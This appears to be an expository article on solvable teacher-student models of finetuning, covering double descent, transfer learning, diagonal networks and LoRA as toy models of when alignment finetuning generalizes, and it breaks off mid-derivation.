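# What solvable teacher-student models say about when alignment finetuning generalizes or collapses

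## What is a solvable teacher-student model, and how can it represent alignment finetuning?

A solvable teacher-student model is a learning problem simple enough that a researcher can calculate how well a trained model will do on new inputs without training one. A fixed rule, the teacher, generates the correct answers. A second rule with adjustable weights, the student, trains on a limited number of those answers. Physicists began using these models to study learning in the 1980s, with methods they had developed for disordered magnets. In *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences*, Dawid, Arnold and colleagues (2022) describe how the deep-learning boom of the 2010s renewed interest in the models, because nobody had a good account of why networks with billions of weights generalize.

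Alignment finetuning is the further training of a pretrained model, on examples or on a reward, to make it behave as its developers intend. Sometimes the intended behaviour carries over to situations the training never covered, but sometimes it doesn't, or the model's outputs shrink to a few stock answers. It is hard to find out why from experiments on large models alone. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, point to the amount of compute and human annotation required. A change to one part of a training pipeline also tends to disturb several others. A toy model is less realistic, but it lets a researcher vary the number of examples or the quality of the labels while holding everything else fixed.

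### Pretraining, examples and rewards

In pretraining, a developer trains a network, starting from random weights, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model, the starting point for finetuning, assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. It will continue a polite letter or a ransom note, whichever the prompt resembles, because the training rewarded only accurate prediction.

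Finetuning on examples continues training a pretrained model on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with a response that people wrote or approved. The feedback is dense because the model receives a correction at every step of the response, but the corrections are only as good as the responses. Patel and colleagues include both features in their model. The student makes T yes-or-no decisions in a row and receives a label for each one, and a fraction of the labels is wrong.

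In finetuning on a reward, the model writes its own answers. A program, or a second network trained on human preferences, scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This feedback can be very sparse. In the solvable version that Patel and colleagues mainly use, the student earns a reward only when all T decisions are right, so a student that guesses at random has a 1 in 64 chance of earning it for T = 6 and a 1 in 4,096 chance for T = 12.

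Developers usually penalize the model for drifting from the reference policy, which is its output distribution before reward optimization. The penalty is the KL divergence from the reference policy, measured in nats, times a strength β. The ideal result of training with this penalty has a closed form, which *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses as its starting point. Each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference policy times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by one unit, the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and 148 times as likely at β = 0.2.

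### Teachers, students and order parameters

In the simplest models, the teacher is a list of d numbers, w*, and its answer to an input x is the weighted sum w*·x or the sign of that sum. The student has the same form but its own weights, w. This set-up has several names, including "single-index models" (*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, 2025).

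The overlap between student and teacher is the cosine of the angle between w and w*. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For yes-or-no answers and Gaussian inputs, the student agrees with the teacher with probability 1/2 + arcsin(overlap)/π. Gaussian here means that each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve, which is not true of real data. An overlap of 0.8 gives 79.5% agreement, however many weights the student has.

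Such a number is called an order parameter: one of the few quantities that determine the behaviour of a very large model. The term comes from physics, where the magnetization of a piece of iron summarizes the state of a huge number of atoms. Patel and colleagues track four order parameters through training: the student's size and its alignment with the teacher, each measured in the useful and the useless directions of the input. Richer models need more, but a short list of lengths and overlaps is still enough in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026), which treats a pretrained attention layer with a small trainable correction.

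Order parameters become predictable in the high-dimensional limit, where the model size d and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed ratio n/d. In a small model, two random datasets of the same size can produce quite different students. As d grows, these random differences average out, much as the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses settles at one half, and every typical dataset gives the same overlap. Physicists call this self-averaging. It allows the theory to describe typical cases. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, contrasts this with classical statistical learning theory, which focuses on worst cases and so must allow for datasets that almost never occur.

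Most of the calculations use two tools. The first, the replica method, handles averages over datasets. One gives every possible student a score that is higher the better it fits the data, adds up the scores, and averages the logarithm of the sum over datasets. The typical values of the order parameters follow from this average. The logarithm is hard to average directly, but whole-number powers of the sum are easier, because the k-th power describes k copies of the student (the replicas), all given the same data. So one computes the average for whole numbers k, finds a formula, and lets k shrink to zero, where the powers give back the logarithm. Elementary mathematics doesn't justify a fractional number of copies, but the answers have held up well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reports that the analyses can be made rigorous for generalized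 linear models, the family that includes the examples here.

Formulas for the error often contain a large random matrix built from the training inputs. A deterministic equivalent is a fixed matrix, or a single number, that can replace it without changing the answer in the high-dimensional limit. Patel and colleagues rely on random-matrix limits of this type. Their equations for the course of training are still approximate, because they truncate an infinite chain of order parameters at four, and they check the result against simulations. In this literature, "solvable" covers approximations of this kind as well as exact theorems.

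### Phase transitions and crossovers

Much of the interest in these models comes from abrupt changes, but how abrupt a change is can depend on the model's size. One example is a perceptron (a student that answers with the sign of a weighted sum) with d weights, given n random inputs with random yes-or-no labels. In the high-dimensional limit, some choice of weights gets every label right when n/d is below 2, and no choice does when n/d is above 2. Dawid and colleagues show this step beside the exact curves for small models, which are smooth and which Thomas Cover worked out in the 1960s. With 10 weights, Cover's formula gives a probability of fitting every label that falls from 98% at 13 examples to 2% at 31. With 1,000 weights, the same fall happens between roughly 1,910 and 2,090 examples.

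A phase transition is a point where an order parameter, or its slope, jumps in the high-dimensional limit. A finite model can show only a smoothed version of the jump, which gets sharper as the model grows. A crossover may also be steep, but it stays smooth at any model size. The two can look identical in a plot from a single network, so telling them apart requires comparing several model sizes to see whether the change keeps getting sharper.

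Small details of the set-up decide whether the error falls suddenly or smoothly. When a perceptron learns from another perceptron and all weights are either +1 or −1, the best achievable error drops suddenly at a critical n/d. With real-valued weights, it declines smoothly, as Dawid and colleagues show in a side-by-side comparison. A large model therefore doesn't necessarily improve suddenly.

### What stands for what

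In a solvable model of alignment finetuning, the student's initial weights represent the base model and the teacher represents the intended behaviour. The initial overlap between them represents how much of that behaviour pretraining has already supplied. This is a drastic simplification, because it reduces "be helpful and don't deceive people" to a direction in space. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) uses this setup, with a base model that has learned one teacher perfectly and then trains on another.

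Patel and colleagues instead use pretraining to set the features that the student computes from its inputs, then freeze those features. No amount of finetuning can recover information that the frozen features discard, whereas enough data can overwrite bad initial weights.

A second teacher can represent an imperfect judge, such as a human rater or a learned reward model. Its weights point near w* but not exactly along it, and the student trains on the judge's answers while the researcher scores it against w*. Suppose all the vectors have length one and the judge has an overlap of 0.9 with the intended behaviour, w*. With unlimited data, the student ends up as a copy of the judge, at a squared distance of 2 − 2·0.9 = 0.2 from w*. More data averages out random labelling mistakes but doesn't correct the error in the judge's direction. Training on the judge therefore improves a base model that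 starts at a squared distance of 0.4 from w*, but doubles the squared distance of one that starts at 0.1.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses a closely related problem, the gap between how well a student mimics a flawed teacher and how well it performs the task. In finetuning on a reward, the gap is instead between a proxy reward and the true reward. The judge supplies the proxy reward, which training optimizes. The intended behaviour defines the true reward, which the proxy is meant to represent.

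### A linear student that starts from pretrained weights

The simplest model with surprising behavior uses noisy examples and no imperfect judge. The student computes w·x on Gaussian inputs x, and each training label is the teacher's answer, w*·x, plus random noise of variance σ². Gradient descent starts at the pretrained weights w0 and runs until the student fits all n examples exactly. The error is the average squared gap between the student's answer and the teacher's noise-free answer on a fresh input, which for these inputs equals |w − w*|².

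With fewer examples than weights, infinitely many students fit the data, and the starting weights determine which one training finds. Every gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so training changes the weights only within the n-dimensional space those inputs span. If the labels are noiseless, the finetuned weights match w* inside the span and keep their pretrained values w0 outside it, as Shachaf and colleagues explain. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, describe this end point as the zero-loss solution closest to the earlier weights.

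The expected error for n below d is

(1 − n/d)·|w* − w0|² + σ²·n/(d − n − 1),

and for n above d it is

σ²·d/(n − d − 1).

The first term is the part of the base model's error that the training data doesn't correct. A random n-dimensional space captures, on average, a fraction n/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, so a fraction 1 − n/d of the original discrepancy remains. The second term is the error from fitting noise. When n is close to d, some combinations of the training inputs nearly cancel, so the student needs very large weight changes to fit small amounts of noise in the labels. When n exceeds d, the student can no longer match every label, and training stops at the lowest attainable loss, which is above zero. Only one set of weights attains that loss, so w0 drops out of the formula.

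Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, proved these expressions for a student that starts at zero. They also apply to finetuning, because w − w0 behaves like a student that starts at zero and whose teacher is w* − w0. The error in their paper also includes the noise in the test label, which adds σ². The formulas hold for any finite n and d except when n is d − 1, d or d + 1, where the expected error is infinite.

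For example, suppose w0 and w* have length one and an overlap of 0.8, with σ² = 0.1 and d = 1,000. The untuned model's error is the squared distance between them, 2 − 2·0.8 = 0.4. With 200 examples, the formula gives a modestly lower error of 0.320 + 0.025 = 0.345. Among sample sizes below d, 500 gives the lowest error, 0.300. With 900 examples, the leftover discrepancy shrinks to 0.040 but the noise term grows to 0.909, for a total of 0.949, more than twice the untuned model's error.

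The order parameters show why the overlap, which had risen to 0.83 at 200 examples, falls to about 0.71 at 900. The student's component along w* has risen from 0.80 to 0.98, so the student has picked up nearly all of the intended behaviour. But its length has also grown from 1 to about 1.38, and all of that growth is fitted noise in directions unrelated to the teacher.

Setting each formula equal to 0.4 gives the thresholds. Finetuning helps when n/d is below about 0.75, hurts between 0.75 and 1.25, and helps again above that. The harmful band extends σ²/|w* − w0|² on either side of n/d = 1. A better base model therefore has a wider harmful band, because the data can reduce its error by less while the noise adds just as much. With an overlap of 0.9, the band runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Once the overlap reaches 0.95, fitting the examples exactly makes the model worse for every n below d.

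These thresholds are points where a smooth curve crosses the level of the untuned model, not phase transitions. The singular point is n = d, where the student's length diverges in the high-dimensional limit.

Statisticians call the shape of the curve double descent, because the error falls, climbs to a peak and falls again. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the theory of the peak back to early work by Manfred Opper and colleagues, and stresses that sample size intuitively matters relative to the complexity of the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that at the other end of the curve, with very many weights per example, a student that starts at zero does about as well as one that always answers zero. Similarly, finetuning on a handful of examples leaves the base model nearly unchanged.

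A student that starts at zero has a squared distance of 1 from the teacher, compared with 0.4 for the pretrained student, so its error is higher by 0.6·(1 − n/d) when n is below d. For d = 1,000, the gap is 0.48 at 200 examples and 0.06 at 900. There is no gap when n is above d. If the pretrained and teacher vectors have unit length, a pretrained start is better than zero whenever their overlap exceeds 0.5. The table compares the two starts for d = 1,000, and its last column shows a student trained with a penalty for moving away from w0.

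| Examples n | From w0, fitted as closely as possible | From zero, fitted as closely as possible | From w0, with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| 200 | 0.345 | 0.825 | 0.338 |
| 500 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.256 |
| 900 | 0.949 | 1.009 | 0.172 |
| 1,100 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0.142 |
| 1,500 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.070 |

Without a penalty it takes more than 1,330 examples to beat what 500 already achieved. With one, every additional example helps.

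The penalized student minimizes its squared error on the examples plus λ·|w − w0|². A huge λ returns the base model and a λ near zero returns the exact fit, so the best value in between cannot do worse than either, and the harmful band disappears. For Gaussian inputs the best value is λ = σ²·d/|w* − w0|², here 250. A deterministic equivalent then reduces the error E, in the high-dimensional limit, to the positive root of a quadratic equation:

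E² + (σ² − (1 − n/d)·|w* − w0|²)·E − σ²·|w* − w0|² = 0.

This root passes smoothly through n = d. The result was already known for students that start at zero. Belkin and colleagues credit it to Trevor Hastie's group, whose *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) covers the high-dimensional limit. Dawid and colleagues report that optimal regularization also removes double descent for a student with a layer of random features.

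Early stopping works for a similar reason. Gradient descent fits the strong directions in the data quickly and the weak ones slowly. The weak directions are where fitting noise requires large weight changes, so stopping before training reaches them keeps the student close to w0 there. As training continues, the student moves from the base model toward the exact fit. The first small steps reduce the expected error at any n, so a well-chosen stopping time always improves on the untuned model.

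The best λ or stopping time depends on the noise level and on a distance to w* that can't be observed directly, so in practice one would tune it on held-out examples. The choice doesn't have to be very precise in this example. At 900 examples, the error is about 0.30 with a penalty ten times too weak and about 0.27 with one ten times too strong, both below the untuned error of 0.4. A penalty a hundred times too weak makes finetuning harmful again, with an error of about 0.96 at n = d. Even then, the peak in error is finite and smooth at any model size, so it is a crossover.

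## When does a pretrained representation help on the new task, and when does it hurt?

The linear student applies its weights directly to its inputs, so pretraining can only set its initial weights. A network with hidden layers first turns its inputs into features, and its last layer, the readout, adds up those features with adjustable weights. Pretraining shapes both the features and the readout. Finetuning can keep the features and retrain only the readout, train every weight, or do something in between.

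Theories of this process use a different baseline from the linear example. They compare the finetuned network with one of the same design that is trained from random weights on only the new examples. If the finetuned network does worse, this is called negative transfer. The comparison isolates what the pretrained representation contributes, though it is an odd baseline for a language model, since nobody would train one from scratch on a few thousand examples of good behaviour.

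### Feature-space overlap

*Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) studies deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. Such a network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has, but its hidden features do change during training. Pretraining uses unlimited data from a source teacher, and finetuning uses n noisy examples from a target teacher. Both teachers have length one and label the same kind of Gaussian inputs, so the tasks differ only in the labelling rule.

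When the initial weights are very small, pretraining collapses all the features onto a single direction, that of the source teacher. Feature-space overlap measures how much of the target rule these features can still express. With only one direction left, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers, and its square is the fraction of the target teacher's squared length that lies along that direction.

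If the features stay frozen, the readout can only rescale that one direction. The expected error is

(1 − overlap²) + (σ² + 1 − overlap²)/(n − 2),

where σ² is again the variance of the label noise. The first term is a floor that no amount of data removes. The second is small even for modest n, because the readout has just one number to estimate. Training afresh has the opposite profile, with no floor but with noise entering through all d directions. The table gives the errors in the high-dimensional limit for an overlap of 0.6 and σ² = 0.04.

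| n/d | Trained afresh | Frozen features | All weights finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Frozen features help up to n/d = 0.39, hurt from there to 0.93, help again up to 1.06, and hurt beyond that. The second helpful range occurs because the error of the network trained from scratch peaks near n = d, as the linear student's does. The frozen network has lower error there even when the overlap is zero, so the gain doesn't depend on the features being relevant to the new task. Tahir and colleagues call this anomalous positive transfer, and in their simulations it disappears when the network trained from scratch has a suitable penalty on its weights.

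Without label noise, frozen features help when n/d is below overlap² and hurt once it exceeds that. Penalizing the size of the readout, a standard remedy for overfitting, only makes performance worse because it shrinks the one useful feature.

When all the weights are trained, the result is the same as in the linear example. If n < d, pretraining helps when the overlap exceeds 1/2 and hurts when it is smaller; if n > d, pretraining has no effect. Depth therefore does not change where full finetuning ends up in this model, though it matters a great deal if the features are frozen.

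Tahir and colleagues prove that several common measures of distance between the source and target datasets, including the KL divergence, need not track the benefit of transfer. In their model, the KL divergence is (1 − overlap)/σ², so it is largest when the target teacher is the exact negative of the source teacher. The frozen feature is still perfect in that case, because the readout only has to flip its sign. A perpendicular target has a smaller divergence, but the frozen feature is useless for it.

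In full finetuning the sign does matter, and at a fixed noise level the divergence ranks source tasks correctly. But it can't show where pretraining stops helping and starts hurting, because halving σ² doubles the divergence without changing the benefit of pretraining. A dataset distance also doesn't measure what a particular network learned, and two networks can learn quite different features from the same data.

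Tahir and colleagues tested the frozen-feature boundary on a nonlinear network with 1,000 hidden units. They made the source teacher by deleting some of the target teacher's 100 hidden units, so the target task needed features that the source task lacked. They measured how the error of a network trained from scratch fell with n (roughly as n to the power −1.18), then predicted the boundary from the point where that error equalled the part of the target that the old features couldn't express. The prediction was accurate when n was large, but less so at smaller n because it ignores the frozen network's sampling error. The result is encouraging, but the test relies on a fitted curve and leaves out full finetuning, which is closer to how developers align language models.

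### Tying the new weights to the old ones

Frozen features and fully free weights are the two ends of a scale. Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, and Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, cover the range between them for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Both groups add a penalty to the training objective:

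(δ/2)·|W − W_source|²,

where W holds the hidden-layer weights. This is the penalty toward w0 from the linear example, except that it leaves the readout free. At δ = 0 the network trains afresh. As δ goes to infinity, the features freeze. Values in between represent ordinary finetuning, although real finetuning often has no such penalty and stays near the old weights only because training is short and gentle.

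Both theories describe a typical network drawn from a distribution that favours low values of the objective, and Lauditi and colleagues also solve ordinary gradient training. The source network stays fixed while the target network adapts to it. Ingrosso and colleagues let the width and the number of examples grow together, and use the replica method to reduce the problem to four order parameters and their conjugates. The order parameter that represents transfer multiplies a source-target kernel, which records how similar each source example is to each target example in the hidden layer.

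In the synthetic tasks of Ingrosso and colleagues, with 800 source and 200 target examples, the best coupling strength δ depended on how many features the tasks shared. When the target task replaced 10% of the source features with new ones, the error kept falling as δ grew, so freezing was best. When it replaced half of them, freezing was no better than training afresh, and only a δ near 1 gave a slight gain.

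On real images, the best coupling strength varied with the dataset and the network's width. Ingrosso and colleagues built pairs of yes-or-no tasks in which the target task replaced one image class in each group with another, with 800 source and 100 target examples. On handwritten characters, stronger coupling steadily improved the result until it levelled off. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a narrower network did best with intermediate coupling and a wider one with very strong coupling.

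In the standard scaling, each hidden weight moves less during training as the network gets wider, until the features hardly change at all. Theorists call this lazy learning, and they call learning that reshapes the features rich. A lazy source network has learned no features to pass on. Once the width reached about ten times the number of source examples, the best coupling improved on no coupling by less than 2%. Narrower networks with a coupling did better than the best uncoupled network of any width, which suggests that the gain came from the source task, not just from restraining the weights.

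Lauditi and colleagues find that transfer works under a different scaling, in which features keep changing during training even at infinite width, so wide networks aren't inherently bad at transfer. A separate setting in their theory, the richness, controls how strongly each stage of training changes the features. When the second stage is lazy, the signal into each hidden unit is a fraction δ/(1 + δ) of its old value plus fresh randomness. That fraction is half at δ = 1 and 90% at δ = 9.

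The best coupling strength also depends on the relative richness of the two stages. In a small linear test, Lauditi and colleagues used the same eight examples for both stages and measured how well the features lined up with the labels. If the source stage was richer, a stronger coupling always improved the alignment. If the target stage was richer, alignment was best with no coupling. With equal richness, the coupling strength hardly mattered. This makes sense because coupling holds the network to the features the source stage produced, so it helps only if the second stage would have produced worse ones. Plenty of target data makes coupling even less useful, provided that the second stage can reshape the features.

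For two linear tasks, the benefit of transfer grew with the overlap between their teachers, as in the deep linear model. But transfer had no effect at zero overlap, whereas full finetuning in the deep linear model hurts at any overlap below 1/2.

The difference probably comes from what the network keeps from pretraining. Tahir and colleagues finetune the complete pretrained network, whose output already matches the source teacher's. At low overlap, a student that initially output zero would start closer to the target. Lauditi and colleagues keep the hidden weights but not the readout, so finetuning doesn't have to undo the old output. Their hidden layer also starts from sizeable random weights that pretraining doesn't erase, so directions the source task didn't use remain available.

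When the tasks are nonlinear, the overlap between their directions doesn't fully determine whether pretraining helps. Lauditi and colleagues pretrained on a linear function of one direction and then trained on its square, with 1,000 source and 20 target examples, and the coupling helped. It hurt when they went from a harder task to an easier one, from a fifth-degree polynomial to a second-degree one, even though the directions had an overlap of 0.8 and there were 400 target examples. The network kept complicated features that the simpler task didn't need, and its error either levelled off too high or fell more slowly. With a sufficiently rich second stage, it eventually caught up with a network trained from scratch.

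On CIFAR-10, Lauditi and colleagues pretrained on two classes with 1,000 examples and finetuned on two different classes with 50. The test loss fell steadily as δ increased, at every richness they tried, and was lowest when both δ and richness were high. Ingrosso and colleagues had found that an intermediate coupling worked best on the same dataset, but they used other classes, twice as many target examples and a different scaling. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but they show that the best coupling depends on more than the dataset.

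### Four regimes in diagonal networks

The coupling penalizes a change to any hidden weight equally. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study which features a network reuses without an explicit penalty. They analyse diagonal linear networks, in which every input coordinate has its own weights. The coefficient on a coordinate is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight, and a second pair of weights handles negative coefficients. After pretraining, the first-layer weights are large on the coordinates that the source task used. The researchers then rebalance the pairs so that the network outputs zero, and reset the second layer to a chosen size, γ. Like the network of Lauditi and colleagues, this one keeps the features from pretraining but not the outputs.

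When n is below d, gradient descent picks, from all the sets of coefficients that fit the data, the one with the lowest total cost, where each coordinate contributes its own cost. For a coefficient z the cost is about z²/(2s) when |z| is much smaller than s, and close to proportional to |z| when it is much larger. The quantity s differs between coordinates:

s = 2c(1 + λ)·(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ².

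Here b is the coordinate's coefficient after pretraining. The absolute scale c measures how large the weights were before pretraining. The relative scale λ runs from −1, where the second layer dominates, to 1, where the first layer does.

If c and γ are very small, s is about 2(1 + λ)·|b| on the coordinates that pretraining used, so reusing a coordinate with a large pretrained coefficient carries a small penalty. If c or γ is very large, s is nearly the same on every coordinate and the network behaves as if it had never been pretrained. As λ approaches −1 with γ at zero, s shrinks toward zero on every coordinate, the penalty becomes proportional to |z|, and training tends toward solutions that use few coordinates. Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes on this basis.

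| Regime | Initialization | Total cost that training minimizes | Target task it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Sum of \|z\| | A few coordinates that pretraining didn't use |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | c near 0, λ near 1 | Sum of z²/\|b\| | The same coordinates as pretraining |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Very large c or γ | Sum of z² | None of the three tasks they compared |
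| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Small c and γ, intermediate λ | Between the first two | A small subset of the pretraining coordinates |

A network can't have both the strongest preference for few coordinates and the strongest preference for old ones. The strongest preference for few coordinates requires a penalty proportional to |z|, which has the same slope on every coordinate regardless of b and so doesn't favor the old ones. In the intermediate regime, the network has both preferences, but each is weaker than it could be alone.

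The best compromise depends on the target task. In one comparison, pretraining used 10% of the coordinates. Lowering λ made generalization worse when the target used all of those coordinates, because it weakened the preference for them. It helped when the target used only a tenth of them, because finding the right few mattered more. Alignment finetuning may resemble the second case if the base model already has the features for good behaviour among many others, but the teacher-student model doesn't establish that.

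In diagonal networks, the relative scale λ changes how the two layers divide the function learned in pretraining, but not the function itself. So two base models can give identical answers after pretraining and still generalize differently after identical finetuning, and testing their behaviour before finetuning wouldn't reveal the difference.

Anguita and colleagues checked the predictions on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, finetuned it on the remaining two, and repeated this for 50 random splits. To vary the relative scale, they multiplied the initial weights of the first layer and the first three of the network's four stages by a constant. Constants below the standard value of 1 improved generalization after finetuning. Larger initial weights throughout the network worsened generalization. Shrinking the readout after pretraining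 helped at intermediate sample sizes.

The smaller constant still helped with 60 pretraining classes and 40 finetuning classes, with a different optimizer, and when the finetuning task was to distinguish two classes of house-number images. The hidden representations also changed as the theory would suggest. After finetuning they had fewer dimensions, nearly all of which came from the pretrained network.

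They also trained a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Pretraining covered three moduli, and finetuning covered those three plus six new ones. A smaller initial embedding generally gave a lower error. The moduli that shared no prime factor with the pretraining ones were noticeably harder.

These experiments support the direction of the effects but don't confirm the exact formula, and the researchers warn against extrapolating to large architectures. In practice, the developer sets c and λ before pretraining begins, so anyone who finetunes an existing model can change only γ, but developers of language models normally keep the pretrained readout.

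### Where the boundary lies and how sharp it is

In all four theories, reusing features helps when the tasks share them and target data are scarce. The theories differ on when reuse starts to hurt, and much of the difference depends on how strongly the set-up constrains the network to what it learned in pretraining. Frozen features hurt whenever there is enough data to learn what they lack. An inherited readout can hurt when overlap is low. A tunable coupling does no harm on average if tuned accurately, because the researcher can always set δ = 0.

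For example, suppose a perceptron's weights start at a·w0, where w0 is a pretrained direction of length one. For each of n correctly labelled examples, training adds the label (+1 or −1) times the input, divided by n. With unlimited data, these additions sum to about 0.80 times the teacher's direction. With limited data, they also contain noise of squared length d/n.

If a is also 0.80, w0 improves the final overlap with the teacher only when its own overlap exceeds 0.26 at n = d, or 0.61 at n = 4d. This threshold rises with more data, whereas in full finetuning of a deep linear network it stays at 1/2 up to n = d. If the researcher instead picks the best a for each case, w0 never reduces the final overlap.

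A change from harm to help need not be a phase transition in the strict sense, though Dhifallah and Lu use the term in the title of their 2021 paper on transfer between perceptrons, *Phase transitions in transfer learning for high-dimensional perceptrons*. In the perceptron above, the overlap with the teacher varies smoothly with a, n/d and the quality of w0. The boundary between harm and help is where this overlap equals the one that training afresh would reach.

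Most of the lines in the phase diagrams of Tahir and colleagues also mark places where two error curves cross without either changing abruptly. This happens at an overlap of 1/2 and at the edges of the frozen-feature regions. The exception is n = d, which is a phase transition. As n/d rises to 1, the effect of full finetuning relative to training from scratch shrinks linearly to zero and then stays there, so its slope jumps at n = d. A penalty for moving away from the old weights turns this transition into a crossover, as in the linear example.

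The coupling theories seem to predict only smooth crossovers between training afresh and using frozen features. In Lauditi and colleagues' linear network with a lazy second stage, the table of similarities between examples combines fresh features, weighted by 1/(1 + δ), with inherited features, weighted by δ²/(1 + δ)². Both weights change smoothly with δ.

The four regimes of the diagonal network also change gradually into one another, because they are limits of a single smooth formula. But one of those limits has a phase transition in the amount of data. When the penalty is exactly the sum of |z|, the problem is the same as in compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse signal from few measurements. If a tenth of the coordinates matter and the labels have no noise, the error reaches zero at n/d of about 0.33, whereas with the sum of z² it reaches zero only at n/d = 1. For any initial scale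 above zero, the penalty is rounded near z = 0, so some error remains until n = d, and the transition at 0.33 becomes a crossover that gets steeper as the scale shrinks.

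## What decides whether a low-rank update learns the right thing?

Developers often freeze a large model's pretrained weights during finetuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a correction that is added to a frozen weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few trainable weights and can change the original matrix in only a few directions. At rank one, the lowest rank, the correction to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has 2,000 trainable weights. Unlike a network with frozen features and a new readout, a network with LoRA can learn a direction that pretraining missed. But errors in the frozen weights stay in the finetuned model and interfere with training the correction.

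*Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (Dayi and Chen, 2024) covers a case without such errors. The teacher is the base model plus a rank-one change, and Dayi and Chen proved that a student starting from the base model finds that change. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Odilon Duranthon, Fabrizio Boncoraglio and Lenka Zdeborová) includes the pretraining stage, so the base model can have errors of its own.

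### One attention layer, trained twice

An attention layer takes in a sequence of T tokens (the pieces a language model divides text into), each represented by D numbers. It computes a score for every pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights, and replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights usually come from softmax, which exponentiates a token's scores and rescales the results to sum to one. In this model the scores depend on a single symmetric D-by-D matrix, which is all the layer has to learn.

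The pretraining teacher uses a matrix S* and adds random noise of strength Δ to its scores. The finetuning teacher uses S* plus a rank-one matrix built from a new direction, w*. The student first learns a matrix Ŝ from N sequences and freezes it. It then trains a vector ŵ on n sequences and adds the corresponding rank-one matrix to Ŝ. N is of order D² because Ŝ has about D²/2 independent entries, and n is of order D because ŵ has D entries. Each stage has its own penalty on large weights.

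When this teacher-student setup is applied to alignment finetuning, S* represents what the base model should already have learned, and w* represents the intended change in behaviour. The overlap between ŵ and w* measures whether finetuning learned the right thing. Five order parameters, scaled to stay finite as D grows, describe the outcome.

| Order parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q0 | Squared size of the teacher's matrix S* |
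| Q | Squared size of the pretrained matrix Ŝ |
| M | Inner product of Ŝ and S*, which is large when they agree |
| q | Squared length of ŵ, in units where w* has length one |
| m | Inner product of ŵ and w* |

The overlap between the two matrices is M/√(Q0·Q), and the overlap between ŵ and w* is m/√q.

### Errors in the base model act as label noise

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Duranthon and colleagues first replace softmax with a linear rule that divides every score by T. For each pair of tokens, the gap between the student's score and the teacher's then has two parts. The first is the frozen score minus the teacher's old score, including its noise. The second, which is the only part finetuning can change, is the contribution of ŵ minus that of w*.

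On a sequence that wasn't in the pretraining data, the frozen score has variance Q, the teacher's noisy old score has variance Q0 + Δ/2, and their covariance is M. (All three double when a token is paired with itself.) The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so the first part has variance

Δ/2 + Q0 − 2M + Q.

Training ŵ on top of a flawed base model is equivalent to training it on top of a perfect one with noisier labels, and the effective noise is the noise in those labels. The flaws are spread over about D² matrix entries, and their correlation with any single direction shrinks like 1/√D, so they average out as the number of finetuning examples grows, unlike the error of an imperfect judge. When examples are plentiful, standard least-squares theory implies that the number needed to reach a given overlap is proportional to the effective noise.

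However, the base model's flaws also enter the test error directly, and more finetuning data doesn't remove them. With the linear rule, the test error on the finetuning task is

(1 + 1/T)·(effective noise + 1 + q² − 2m²).

Before finetuning, q and m are both 0. A perfect update has q = m = 1, which lowers the second bracket by 1 and leaves the effective noise unchanged.

For example, suppose T = 2, Δ = 0.5, Q0 = 1.5, Q = 2 and M = 1.2, so that Ŝ and S* have an overlap of 0.69. The effective noise is 0.25 + 1.5 − 2.4 + 2 = 1.35, compared with 0.25 for a perfect base model and 1.75 for no base model (Ŝ = 0). The test error is 3.53 before finetuning and 2.03 after a perfect update.

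A base model does more harm than good when Q is greater than 2M. If Ŝ and S* have the same size, this happens when their overlap is below 1/2, the same threshold as for full finetuning in the deep linear model.

### Rescaling the frozen weights

Some of the effective noise comes from Ŝ having the wrong size, which is easy to fix. Multiplying every frozen score by a factor g changes Q to g²Q and M to gM, so the effective noise becomes Δ/2 + Q0 − 2gM + g²Q. The derivative with respect to g is 2gQ − 2M, which is zero at g = M/Q. At that value the effective noise is

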